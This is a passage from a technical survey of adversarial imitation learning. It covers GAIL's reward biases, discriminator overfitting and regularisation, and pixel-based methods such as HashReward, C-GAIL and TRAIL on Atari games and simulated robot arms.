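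Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and introduced *absorbing states* to correct it. When an episode ends in either the demonstrations or the learner's data, the program adds a step into a state that leads only to itself, so the episode formally continues. An extra bit in the observation marks this state, which the discriminator scores like any other.

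With the useless discriminator, the learner now earns 0.69 a step whether it is standing or in the absorbing state, so falling and standing both give a total of 69.3. A working discriminator gives the absorbing state a low score if the learner ends up there more often than the expert, and a high score if the expert ends up there more often, perhaps because it finishes the task and stops. The incentive to end an episode therefore comes from the demonstrations instead of the sign of the reward formula.

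On the five tasks where episodes can end early, Orsini and colleagues found that, without absorbing states, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards. This advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added, and the researchers concluded that the bias had driven much of the learning. With absorbing states, $\log D-\log(1-D)$ did best on every task with machine demonstrations.

This casts some doubt on the 2016 results, which came from $-\log(1-D)$ without absorbing states. But the bias can't explain all of them. GAIL matched the expert with four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. It also scored more than 10,000 points on Humanoid, where standing earns about 5,000.

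### Learning from old attempts

GAIL updates its policy using only data from the current policy, whereas an *off-policy* algorithm also trains on old experience stored in a replay buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues paired a discriminator with an off-policy algorithm and reduced environment interaction by a factor of 10 on average.

Orsini and colleagues confirmed the reduction in steps with three off-policy algorithms, all of which needed far fewer steps than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of the algorithm in GAIL. The three performed about equally well. In most environments, never deleting anything from the buffer worked best, and the discriminator also worked best when trained on a long history of the learner's behaviour. With such a history, it compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, a case GAIL's derivation doesn't cover.

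Two other ways to reduce the practice needed helped little. Starting from a cloned policy gave a very small gain in most environments. Mixing expert steps into the policy's training data also helped only slightly, but on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 of the policy's own did significant harm.

Some off-policy versions also fail outright. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated training 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker with five versions of GAIL. Three used a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. On average, more than 36% of the runs with these three versions diverged, usually early, and never recovered. The two versions with a stochastic policy always converged, but about ten times more slowly.

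To explain this, Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. For an expert action $a$ and a curve centered at $h$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $h$ is $(a-h)/\sigma^2$. A miss of 0.1 gives a gradient of 10 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 1,000 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. They present a theorem that the policy's gradient therefore grows without limit when the learner misses the expert's action. But their formula multiplies this term by the policy's probability density at $a$. They don't account in the proof for the fact that, for a fixed miss, this density falls to zero much faster than $1/\sigma^2$ grows.

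Their measurements are more convincing. In several of the deterministic runs, returns were near zero when the discriminator's output came extremely close to 1, where the reward $-\log(1-D)$ grows without bound. Capping the reward at 5, its value when $D$ is about 0.993, prevented most of the failures and kept the speed.

Wang and colleagues also argue that $\log D-\log(1-D)$ is safer because it reaches any cap at a higher $D$. This is true, but it reaches a cap of 5 at $D = 0.99331$, compared with 0.99326 for the other reward, and so small a gap can hardly explain a difference in stability. Orsini and colleagues found that capping gave at most small gains with either reward, perhaps because most of their discriminators were already restrained in other ways.

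### Restraining the discriminator

A discriminator that separates the two datasets too well can give all of the learner's attempts the same low score, so that a slightly better attempt scores no higher than a bad one. *Regularisation* is any restriction that prevents this.

Orsini and colleagues compared seven kinds of discriminator regularisation. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the discriminator's output can't change faster than its input, worked best overall. Two standard tools of supervised learning worked nearly as well: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, but on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant the discriminator did about as well without it. Many earlier papers had tested only these easier bodies, where the difference wouldn't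 have shown up.

The best discriminators were also simple, with a single hidden layer. Without effective regularisation, they worked best at a learning rate of one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

Human demonstrations changed several of these rankings. The discriminator needed more regularisation, fewer units and a lower learning rate, and it worked better when it received only states as input. The best reward was again $-\log(1-D)$, although it had been the weaker choice on Humanoid and the pen task when absorbing states were used.

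Orsini and colleagues suggest that the cause is the learner's inability to match the expert exactly. The human operators sometimes paused to think, and they decided for themselves when they had finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. The Jensen-Shannon divergence bounds the penalty for these unavoidable differences, but the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which corresponds to $\log D-\log(1-D)$, does not.

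Two tasks are too few to establish that explanation. The scores also measure success at the task more than similarity to the demonstrator. The best hammering agent scored 5.39 on a scale where the human demonstrations score 1, and the researchers suspect that some of those demonstrations had failed. Still, the changed rankings are a good reason not to choose a method for human data based on its results with machine experts.

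### Simpler methods on equal terms

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave seven methods the same tuning budget and advised people to consider non-adversarial ones first. Their best performer was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which replaces the discriminator with a fixed formula for the similarity of two steps. The reward for a step is its average similarity to the expert's steps minus its average similarity to the learner's own. These are some of the average scores:

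| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| PPO with the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

The adversarial methods did badly, but not entirely because of the discriminator. Every method except cloning used PPO, which reached only half the demonstrations' score on Walker even with the true reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also left out absorbing states and trained GAIL on $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is negative whenever the discriminator correctly classifies the learner's behaviour. GAIL scored 13 points on Hopper, with almost no variation across five runs, and may have learned to fall early. AIRL used the same reward and did better, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

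Their advice is sensible for compact observations, where cloning takes little effort to try and a fixed similarity formula can work. It is less useful for camera images, because GMMIL can't learn which features matter. GMMIL also used more than 10 gigabytes of memory with common settings, ten times as much as the other methods.

### A reward formula found by search

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept the discriminator and looked for a better way to turn its output into a reward. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, pairs of existing reward formulas as program code, along with a score for each, and it wrote new formulas that combined them. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate on a miniature version of the video game Space Invaders. They scored the candidate by the Wasserstein distance between the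 policy's behaviour and the expert's, and the best candidates became the parents of the next round. After three hours and 200 candidates, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big),$$

where $x=\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ compares the expert's visits with the learner's.

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for bad behaviour. At $x=-2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with a nearly random policy, it is 0.002, less than 1% of the 0.25 it gives for a perfect match. GAIL's reward at $x=-2$ is 0.13, or 18% of its value at a match. The researchers think that rewarding poor behaviour this much makes GAIL's training noisy. Two simpler S-shaped formulas that gave more reward for poor behaviour also did worse.

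The resulting method, DAIL, clearly beat the older rewards on two other miniature games. On five MuJoCo tasks, it had a higher mean score than its rivals but a slightly lower median than AIRL's reward. Its advantage over GAIL depended on regularisation. On the three games, DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL 0.32 with spectral normalisation, but without regularisation DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL 0.85.

The sign of the reward probably accounts for part of the gain. Episodes in the games varied in length, and Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of two older rewards there to their mostly negative values, which encouraged the policy to end episodes early. In Space Invaders, a player who survives longer has more time to score, so a search on that game wouldn't select against a formula that is always positive. But GAIL's reward is also always positive, so the formula's shape must have helped too.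 On the MuJoCo tasks, every episode had the same length, which removes the bias, and the formula's advantage was smaller. The formula doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee, and Chirra and colleagues didn't test it on full Atari games.

### Discriminators built from generative models

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small discriminator with a more expressive one built from *flow matching*, a technique for generating data from noise. The method mixes a real state-action pair $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. A network takes this mixture as input and learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$, which leads from noise to data. The network's error is small for pairs like those it trained on.

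The network also receives a label, "expert" or "learner". Let $d_E$ and $d_L$ be its average squared errors on a pair under the two labels. The discriminator is

$$D=\frac{e^{-d_E}}{e^{-d_E}+e^{-d_L}},$$

and the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ then simplifies to $d_L-d_E$. A pair earns a positive reward if the network predicts it better as expert behaviour than as the learner's.

The policy remains a small ordinary network, because reinforcement learning on a flow model is slow and unstable. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), largely the same group refined a second training signal. The flow model generates an expert-like action in the states the learner visits, and training moves the policy's action toward it. This resembles DAgger, with a learned model in place of the expert.

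The combined flow-based method had the best final performance on five of six navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks. It was also more robust to changed conditions. In a task where a hand rotates a cube, slightly increasing the random variation in the starting and goal positions cut GAIL's success rate from about 91% to nearly 50%, while the flow-based method stayed above 95% at 1.5 times the original variation. However, it depended on reasonable demonstrations. On Walker, when the expert scored only 265, the method scored 99 and a cloned diffusion policy scored 247.

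These results don't establish that a richer discriminator is better by itself. Wan and colleagues report that the reward alone didn't match the combined method, and their first paper warned that such an expressive discriminator easily overfits the demonstrations and misleads the learner elsewhere. This warning is consistent with the success of small discriminators in the 2021 study. The two papers also share their Walker figures, so they aren't independent confirmation.

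### From running bodies to harder tasks

Settings that work on one of these bodies partly carry over to the others. Orsini and colleagues combined their best settings into one configuration, which performed well on all ten tasks when they changed only the discriminator's learning rate and the normalisation for each. But findings from the easy cases did not reliably carry over, even within this narrow range. Regularisation had looked unnecessary on the four easier bodies, and the best reward for machine demonstrations wasn't the best for human ones.

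A task with few inputs can also be hard. In the board game Klask, two players move pegs with magnets from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested imitation on a robotic version of the game and its simulator. The observation is 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, and the action is a two-dimensional velocity. But the pegs and ball collide at speed, and the opponent's play affects which states the learner encounters.

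After about 5 million simulated steps, GAIL's policy played badly, even though its training curves looked healthy. The discriminator was right 55% to 60% of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a discriminator that can't distinguish expert from learner. The policy drifted passively toward the center and scored barely more goals against itself than a cloned policy did. It also more often steered its peg into a goal, which ends the episode.

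Sohm and colleagues then varied only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's output. The output rose steadily as the peg got closer, so the discriminator had learned a sensible feature of expert play, but the rise was only from 0.50 to 0.52. Under GAIL's original reward, this raises the reward per step only from 0.69 to 0.74, a weak incentive for the policy to approach the ball.

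Something other than the weak signal may have ruined the play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 meters per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone, which would be a spurious feature because the speed limits came from the set-up. But a discriminator that fully used speed would have been right almost every time, not 60% of the time. To stabilise training, the researchers had frozen the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%, so its middling accuracy may reflect the freezing rather than any resemblance between learner and expert.

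Cloning's predictions of the expert's actions kept improving as the demonstrations increased from 80,000 to 5 million steps, but its results in the game stayed flat, slightly below the expert's. The GAIL result comes from a single trained policy, and Sohm and colleagues don't present it as a fundamental limit of the method. It does show that a balanced discriminator is poor evidence of good imitation, even with 12 inputs. In Klask the failure was visible in the goals, but on a task without a score, somebody would have had to watch the policy to notice it.

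## Atari and other video games from pixels

Researchers usually shrink the Atari screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stack the last four frames, so that the input shows which way a ball or a car is moving. This gives a policy 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for Humanoid, the largest body in the 2016 tests.

Policies can handle an input of this size. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) reports that reinforcement learning on the game's own score had by then outperformed people on 70% of Atari games, but no method that infers a reward from demonstrations had reached human level on Atari.

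### A first attempt

Tucker and colleagues started from AIRL, whose discriminator contains a recoverable reward. For both the policy and the discriminator, they used convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small filters at every position. They trained the policy with PPO, using eight demonstration trajectories per game from expert PPO policies trained on the true score. On Atari, this version never did better than random play.

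Besides size, video games are difficult because a small change in an action can change the reward abruptly. A shot that misses by a pixel earns nothing, whereas in a walking task, moving slightly faster earns slightly more. An expert may also dodge an obstacle sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, and a discriminator that blends the two can steer the learner into the obstacle.

The researchers made three changes, including adding play from earlier policies to the discriminator updates, for up to about 16,000 steps. Each update had previously used only the learner's latest 1,024 steps and an equal number from the expert. They also rescaled the rewards after each update to keep their average and spread constant, because PPO's estimates of future reward depend partly on rewards from earlier discriminators.

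The third change was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Ordinary autoencoders often failed to preserve the ball, which covers only a few pixels. Tucker and colleagues built one that assigns each pixel to one of a few kinds of object, each with its own typical shade, and trained it on frames from random play. Only the discriminator received the compressed image.

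On Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert, though results varied widely between runs. Most of the gain came from the extra data, and the autoencoder added nothing. On the Atari racing game Enduro, the original version scored zero, like a random policy. With more data, the learner scored some points, whether or not it used the autoencoder. It learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and its score remained far below the expert's, which was over 400.

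The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training schedule. To collect more play, the researchers ran more policy updates per discriminator update, which may have helped by itself.

### Has the discriminator memorised the expert?

The policy can learn from millions of frames of its own play, but the discriminator's only examples of expert play are the demonstrations. With 28,224 numbers per input and eight recordings, the discriminator can find some pattern that identifies the recorded frames without learning anything about good driving, a problem called *discriminator overfitting*.

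Overfitting undermines the reward because even a learner that drove exactly like the expert would produce new frames, with the other cars in different places. A discriminator that accepts only the expert frames it was trained on would reject these, so excellent driving would get no more reward than bad driving.

Tucker and colleagues tested the discriminator for overfitting by running it on held-out trajectories from the same expert and measuring how often it classified the frames as the learner's. They considered 50% ideal and treated any higher rate as a sign of overfitting.

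The 50% target makes sense only once the learner matches the expert and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. While the learner plays badly, a good discriminator should recognise nearly all of the expert's new frames, so even a rate of 40% could mean it has memorised many of its training frames. A stricter check would compare its rate on unseen expert frames with its rate on the expert frames used in training.

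On both games, the discriminator rejected drastically fewer unseen expert frames when it had more data. On Enduro, the autoencoder helped even more. With 1,024 compressed frames, the discriminator rejected fewer unseen expert frames than with 16 times as many raw ones. Yet the amount of data affected how well the policy drove more than the autoencoder did. Accepting new expert frames is therefore necessary for a useful reward but not sufficient. Compressed images may have lost details that matter for driving, and Tucker and colleagues note that random play rarely reaches the important parts of a game.

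Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward*, found the same problem when they tracked GAIL's reward during training on Q*bert. The learner's game score rose, but its reward from the discriminator did not, because the discriminator had become so good at distinguishing the learner's play from the demonstrator's that it no longer rewarded improvement.

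They also tested simulated bodies, giving the policy the usual compact observations and the discriminator a camera image. GAIL had matched the expert on HalfCheetah in 2016, but in this test it scored −1,198 to the expert's 1,189. This suggests that the discriminator can fail when given images, even if the policy's task is no harder than before. But training lasted only 1 million steps, compared with 25 million in 2016, and the discriminator received a single still frame, which doesn't show speed.

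### How good were the experts?

Three studies report GAIL's scores on some of the same Atari games, but their experts differ so much that the scores are hard to compare.

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) deliberately used weak demonstrators, PPO policies whose training they had stopped early. They gave each method ten demonstrations and reported the best of three runs. Cai and colleagues used fully trained experts, 20 trajectories and 10 million training steps, with three runs per game. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) used PPO experts and averaged ten runs, but they don't give the number of demonstrations or training steps with their Atari scores.

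| Study | Player | Beam Rider | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Demonstrator | 1,524 | 3.7 | 770 | 524 |
| | GAIL | 1,778 | −3.4 | 738 | 554 |
| Cai and colleagues | Expert | 2,139 | 21.0 | 4,750 | 1,835 |
| | GAIL | 854 | −18.4 | 3,634 | 761 |
| Luo and colleagues | Expert | 2,637 | 21.3 | 599 | 1,840 |
| | GAIL | 1,088 | −1.7 | −7 | 1,474 |

When GAIL imitated Brown and colleagues' demonstrator on Seaquest, it scored 554 points, more than the demonstrator. With Cai and colleagues' expert, it scored 761, but this was only 41% of the expert's score, so the better GAIL player looks worse when scores are given as a percentage of the demonstrator's. On Q*bert, Luo and colleagues' expert scored less than the demonstrator that Brown and colleagues had deliberately made weak.

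Some of the Atari results that Luo and colleagues report can't be ordinary game scores. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the winning margin can't be 21.3, and Q*bert scores can't be negative. Their Atari results therefore deserve less weight than the others.

GAIL did poorly even when it learned from weak demonstrators. Brown and colleagues tested seven games, and behavioural cloning outscored GAIL on five of them, including Breakout, where cloning scored 30 and GAIL scored 0.3. Cloning learned from ten recordings of whole games, so it wasn't handicapped by thinned demonstrations as it had been in the 2016 experiments.

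They also ran a control experiment without demonstrations, in which a policy received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. This policy outscored GAIL on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. On Q*bert it scored 17,074, compared with GAIL's 738. It failed on Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can last indefinitely by doing nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence of imitation on many Atari games, because staying alive earns a lot of points.

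Brown and colleagues' own method, D-REX, shows that ten weak demonstrations can be enough to train a useful reward on pixels. It clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone worse by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. A network learns a reward that ranks the less random games higher, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise it. Brown and colleagues hid the score display and similar indicators from the network because they would have been spurious features. On six of the seven games, D-REX beat both the best demonstration and the survival reward. On Q*bert, it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

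D-REX learns its reward from play ranging from bad to good, then keeps that reward fixed while the policy trains. GAIL's discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from the current learner, which it can do without ranking play of intermediate quality.

### Compressing the image with labels

Overfitting comes from too many inputs and too few demonstrations, so shrinking the input can be a remedy. Cai and colleagues tried this by adding an autoencoder to GAIL, and the score rose on 6 of 15 Atari games and fell on 9. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the image, which may be scenery. They also tested variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL), which limits how much information about the image reaches the discriminator. It beat GAIL on only 8 of the 15 games.

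Their own method, HashReward, trains the compression and the discriminator together. An autoencoder turns each frame into a code of $l$ numbers, each close to $-1$ or $1$. The discriminator receives this code and the action. Besides the error in rebuilding the image, the training loss has a term for each pair of frames, with codes $b_i$ and $b_j$:

$$\tfrac12\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2\ \text{ if both come from the same player},\qquad \tfrac12\max\big(2l-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2,\,0\big)\ \text{ if not.}$$

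The first expression pulls the codes of one player's frames together, and the second pushes the codes of different players apart. Each differing bit adds 4 to the squared distance, so the push stops once half the bits differ.

Pushing the learner's and expert's codes apart helps an already overconfident discriminator separate the players, but two limits apply. The target difference of half the bits is only the average for two random codes, and the code must also preserve enough of the image to rebuild it. Cai and colleagues argue that the balance between separating the players and preserving the image is what matters. On Q*bert, the learner's codes clearly differed from the expert's after 1 million steps but were close to them after 10 million, and the reward rose along with the game score.

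HashReward beat GAIL on all 15 games:

| Game | GAIL | VAIL | HashReward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 27 | 2 | 85 | 96 |
| Breakout | 10 | 24 | 68 | 144 |
| Enduro | 27 | 120 | 220 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 298 | 1,317 | 1,463 | 3,163 |
| Pong | −18.4 | −18.8 | −5.3 | 21.0 |
| Q*bert | 3,634 | 3,261 | 4,554 | 4,750 |
| Space Invaders | 342 | 347 | 546 | 744 |

This is by far the strongest evidence that adversarial imitation can learn Atari games from pixels, because the experts were good and the games varied. But Cai and colleagues' count of five expert-level games is generous, since it includes Space Invaders, where HashReward reached 73% of the expert's score. On Breakout, Enduro and Ms. Pac-Man, it reached less than half.

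In one recorded Pong sequence, HashReward's learner copied the expert's hardest shot, a hit with the short edge of the paddle, which none of the other methods managed. It still lost its games by five points on average.

HashReward also needed long pretraining for its autoencoder, on frames from the expert and from random play. Removing the terms that force the code toward $-1$ and $1$ lowered the score on 14 of the 15 games.

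### Holding the discriminator near one half

C-GAIL tries to stabilize training and does not change the image. Luo and colleagues used control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system to a desired state and keep it there. They wrote equations for how the policy and the discriminator change during training. The desired state is a policy equal to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere. They checked whether this state is an *equilibrium*, a point where both stop changing.

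With an entropy bonus, matching the expert exactly is not the learner's best policy. In the earlier example of an expert who chooses A 80% of the time, a learner that does the same receives a reward of 0.69 for either action. The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, then makes a more even mixture slightly better, so the learner drifts back below 80%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL can't converge to the expert even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that this holds only if the entropy bonus has a nonzero weight, and Ho and Ermon mostly didn't use the bonus.

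Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)]-\frac{k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi_E}\big[(D-\tfrac12)^2\big].$$

A larger $k$ makes the penalty pull the output more strongly toward one half. Without the penalty, the best discriminator gives a frame a score of 1 if it occurs only in the demonstrations and 0 if it occurs only in the learner's play. With $k=10$, the highest value Luo and colleagues tried on simulated bodies, these scores become 0.65 and 0.35. The rewards stay moderate, but a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations can still give every learner frame the same score of 0.35.

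The theory also includes a correction to the policy, which is the part that would stop the drift. C-GAIL omits this correction because computing it requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm therefore has no convergence guarantee, and any benefit must come from damping the discriminator's swings rather than from creating the missing equilibrium.

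Damping seems to help on simulated bodies. When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DAC and trained with four demonstrations, training on Hopper converged five times faster. On all five bodies, the states the learner visited were less than half as far from the expert's as without the penalty.

C-GAIL beat GAIL on four of five Atari games. It raised the score from 1,088 to 1,835 on Beam Rider and from 13,943 to 23,913 on Hero, where the expert scored 27,814. It scored 429 on Q*bert, where the expert scored 599, and did slightly worse than GAIL on Seaquest.

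On Pong, C-GAIL raised the average score only from GAIL's −1.7 to 0.3, while the expert wins every point. The standard deviation across runs fell from 18 to 9. Scores range from −21 to 21, so GAIL's spread means that some runs played almost perfectly while others lost nearly every point. A smaller spread with little change in the average is what one would expect from a method that stabilises training without making the discriminator better at recognising good play.

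### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial imitation from pixels hasn't matched strong players across the Atari games. Recent work has either added other sources of reward or used smaller games.

Curiosity is the most successful addition so far, at least by game score. In *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020) trained a network to predict the next frame, using a recording that stops when the player first loses a life, which can be after as few as 562 steps. Their method, GIRIL, rewards the learner wherever the prediction is wrong, which draws it toward situations the recording doesn't cover. They reported scores above the expert's on all six games they tried. But GIRIL outscored Cai and colleagues' experts on only one of 15 games and scored zero on Enduro.

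Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combined this curiosity reward with a GAIL-style discriminator and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They used only a tenth of a one-life recording. VAIL alone scored below the expert on average and beat it only on the game Krull, while the combined method averaged 5.33 times the expert's score.

Adding curiosity is an impressive way to score points from very little data, but it doesn't make the learner imitate the expert more closely. The objective subtracts a curiosity term from the gap between expert and learner, so the policy that minimises it differs from the expert's by design. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity can lead the learner to pursue goals that the demonstrations don't imply. It works on Atari because exploring a game usually means surviving and scoring. On a task where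 the expert avoids certain states for good reason, the curiosity term would reward the learner for entering them.

Chirra and colleagues used a search to find a reward formula that did well on miniature versions of Atari games. They left the full set of 57 games to future work because it required more computing power than they had. It is therefore unknown whether a better reward formula helps when the input is a large image, and a formula can't restore information that an overfitted discriminator doesn't provide.

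Discriminator overfitting is still a common complaint. *NIL* (2025), which replaces the discriminator with direct comparisons to generated videos, identifies rapid overfitting as the main drawback of adversarial methods. Sohm and colleagues, whose GAIL policy played Klask badly, suggest giving the discriminator a history of observations, because a single moment can show where the peg is but not how a player builds an attack. They also found that their discriminator had learned to use closeness to the ball, one of the hand-written terms in the expert's own reward, so a discriminator that can't train a good player might still help someone decide what to reward.

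## Robots controlled from camera images

The discriminators in the Atari experiments memorised the few expert frames they had. A robot's discriminator can do the same, but it can also learn to tell demonstrations from practice by consistent differences in the images, such as the lighting or the wear on the gripper. These differences can arise because demonstrations and practice usually happen at different times, and more recordings won't fix the problem. Testing the discriminator on unseen expert frames doesn't reveal it, because those frames show the same lighting and gripper as the ones it trained on.

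### How a better learner spoils the discriminator

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) described how such a spurious feature takes over during training. Suppose the block-stacking arm's tower is standing in 80% of the expert's frames but, at first, in only 5% of the learner's. A shadow falls across the table in 90% of the expert's frames and half of the learner's.

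If the two features are independent, the best discriminator's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, is the sum of one term per feature. Early in training, a standing tower adds 4.3 to the reward and a shadow adds 2.2. Once 70% of the learner's frames show a standing tower, the tower adds only 0.5, while the shadow still adds 2.2.

The arm can't move the shadow, so the shadow only adds noise here, and the arm can still learn from the remaining 0.5. The problem is much worse if the shadow appears in every expert frame and in none of the learner's. The discriminator can then tell expert frames from the learner's by the shadow alone, so GAIL's reward is near zero whatever the arm does.

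This problem affects image generators less than robot policies. A policy controls only the robot's arm, but a generator controls every pixel, so it can learn to draw a shadow that appears in real photographs.

### Training on frames with no task in them

TRAIL, the remedy from Żołna and colleagues, needs two extra sets of images in which the task has not yet started, one from the expert's recordings and one from the learner's. If a discriminator can tell these two sets apart, it must be using something irrelevant to the task. The simplest way to get such images is to take the first few frames of each episode. The team used the first 10, and on two tasks any number from 1 to 20 worked well.

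Let $G$ be the usual discriminator score, the sum of $\log D$ over expert frames and $\log(1-D)$ over learner frames. With $s_E$ and $s_A$ for ordinary frames and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ for the early ones, TRAIL's discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy on the early frames}\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. While the discriminator's accuracy on the early frames is at least one half, the level expected from guessing, the second term trains it to misclassify them, which makes it unlearn whatever features it was using. When accuracy falls below one half, the term is zero. Nobody has to identify the spurious features.

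The early frames have to contain them, so the first ten frames won't help if the operator's hand appears only near the end of a demonstration. The paper acknowledges that suitable frames may be hard to find for some tasks in which the difference between the two sets of images changes over time.

TRAIL also restarts the learner's episode early, once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps in a row. After the arm succeeds, its frames look just like the expert's, which pushes the discriminator to rely on spurious features to tell them apart. Restarting early keeps successful frames rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert.

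### What the simulated arms learned

All tests ran in the MuJoCo simulator, with models of two commercial robot arms, the Jaco and the Sawyer. People steered the simulated arms with a 3D controller to record 100 demonstrations for each task. The policy received one or two camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, plus readings from the arm's joints and sensors. An episode lasted 200 steps, and the score was the number of steps on which the task was complete, so a policy could outscore the demonstrators by finishing sooner.

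TRAIL reached human-level performance on all four main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking with a toy banana, and inserting a block. Plain GAIL failed, although the paper elsewhere calls its performance on lifting satisfactory. Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting but did not solve the other tasks. Reinforcement learning also managed only lifting, even though it had the demonstrations to train on as well as the true reward, which it received only when the task was complete. These results suggest that a discriminator's step-by-step reward can be more useful than a correct reward that the arm almost never receives.

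The researchers then made the gripper a different shade in the demonstrations, a spurious feature meant to mimic wear on a real robot. TRAIL still lifted the block and outscored the demonstrator. GAIL did worse than before, even with the shortened episodes.

In another test, the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The expert and learner now used identical robots, but GAIL's discriminator still reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It classified the expert's frames in 25 new demonstrations as the learner's, while TRAIL's discriminator gave new and old demonstrations similar scores. To confirm that GAIL's discriminator was relying on the blocks, the researchers started the learner's episodes from the same 100 arrangements, so that the positions no longer identified the expert. GAIL with shortened episodes then did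 much better.

These are approximate best scores out of 200 within 12 hours of training, with and without *data augmentation*, which randomly crops and rotates the discriminator's images and changes their brightness and contrast:

| | Lifting, augmented | Lifting, not augmented | Extra blocks, augmented | Extra blocks, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with shortened episodes | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
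| TRAIL | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL did far better than GAIL, but only when both used augmentation, the common technique of distorting the training images. Without augmentation, TRAIL's result fell from 180 to 10, so on this task augmentation mattered just as much as the early-frame penalty.

One control experiment replaced the trained discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame, nearly the same scheme as SQIL. This simulated a discriminator that relies entirely on a spurious feature. The arm still reached about half of TRAIL's score on lifting, but scored fewer than 5 points with the extra blocks. Partial success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about the task.

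The paper presents TRAIL as working without the expert's actions. This is true of the discriminator, but in the published pseudocode the policy is also trained on the demonstrations, including their actions. During the 12 hours that the paper reports, 32 or 128 simulated arms practised in parallel, so the total robot time was much longer.

### Is generic regularisation enough?

Żołna and colleagues argue that regularisation and augmentation alone can't, in general, solve the problem. If a shadow and a standing tower separate the two datasets equally well, nothing in the data shows which of them matters. Limiting the discriminator more strongly might even make it rely on the shadow, if the shadow is easier to detect.

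The researchers' own tests mostly support this. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the large comparison on simulated bodies, improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still did poorly when there were extra blocks. A cruder restriction helped more. The researchers put a tiny discriminator on top of an image network with fixed, random weights, so that it couldn't learn new visual features. With shortened episodes, this was the only method besides TRAIL to beat cloning on the task with extra blocks, though it scored clearly lower than TRAIL and still overfitted.

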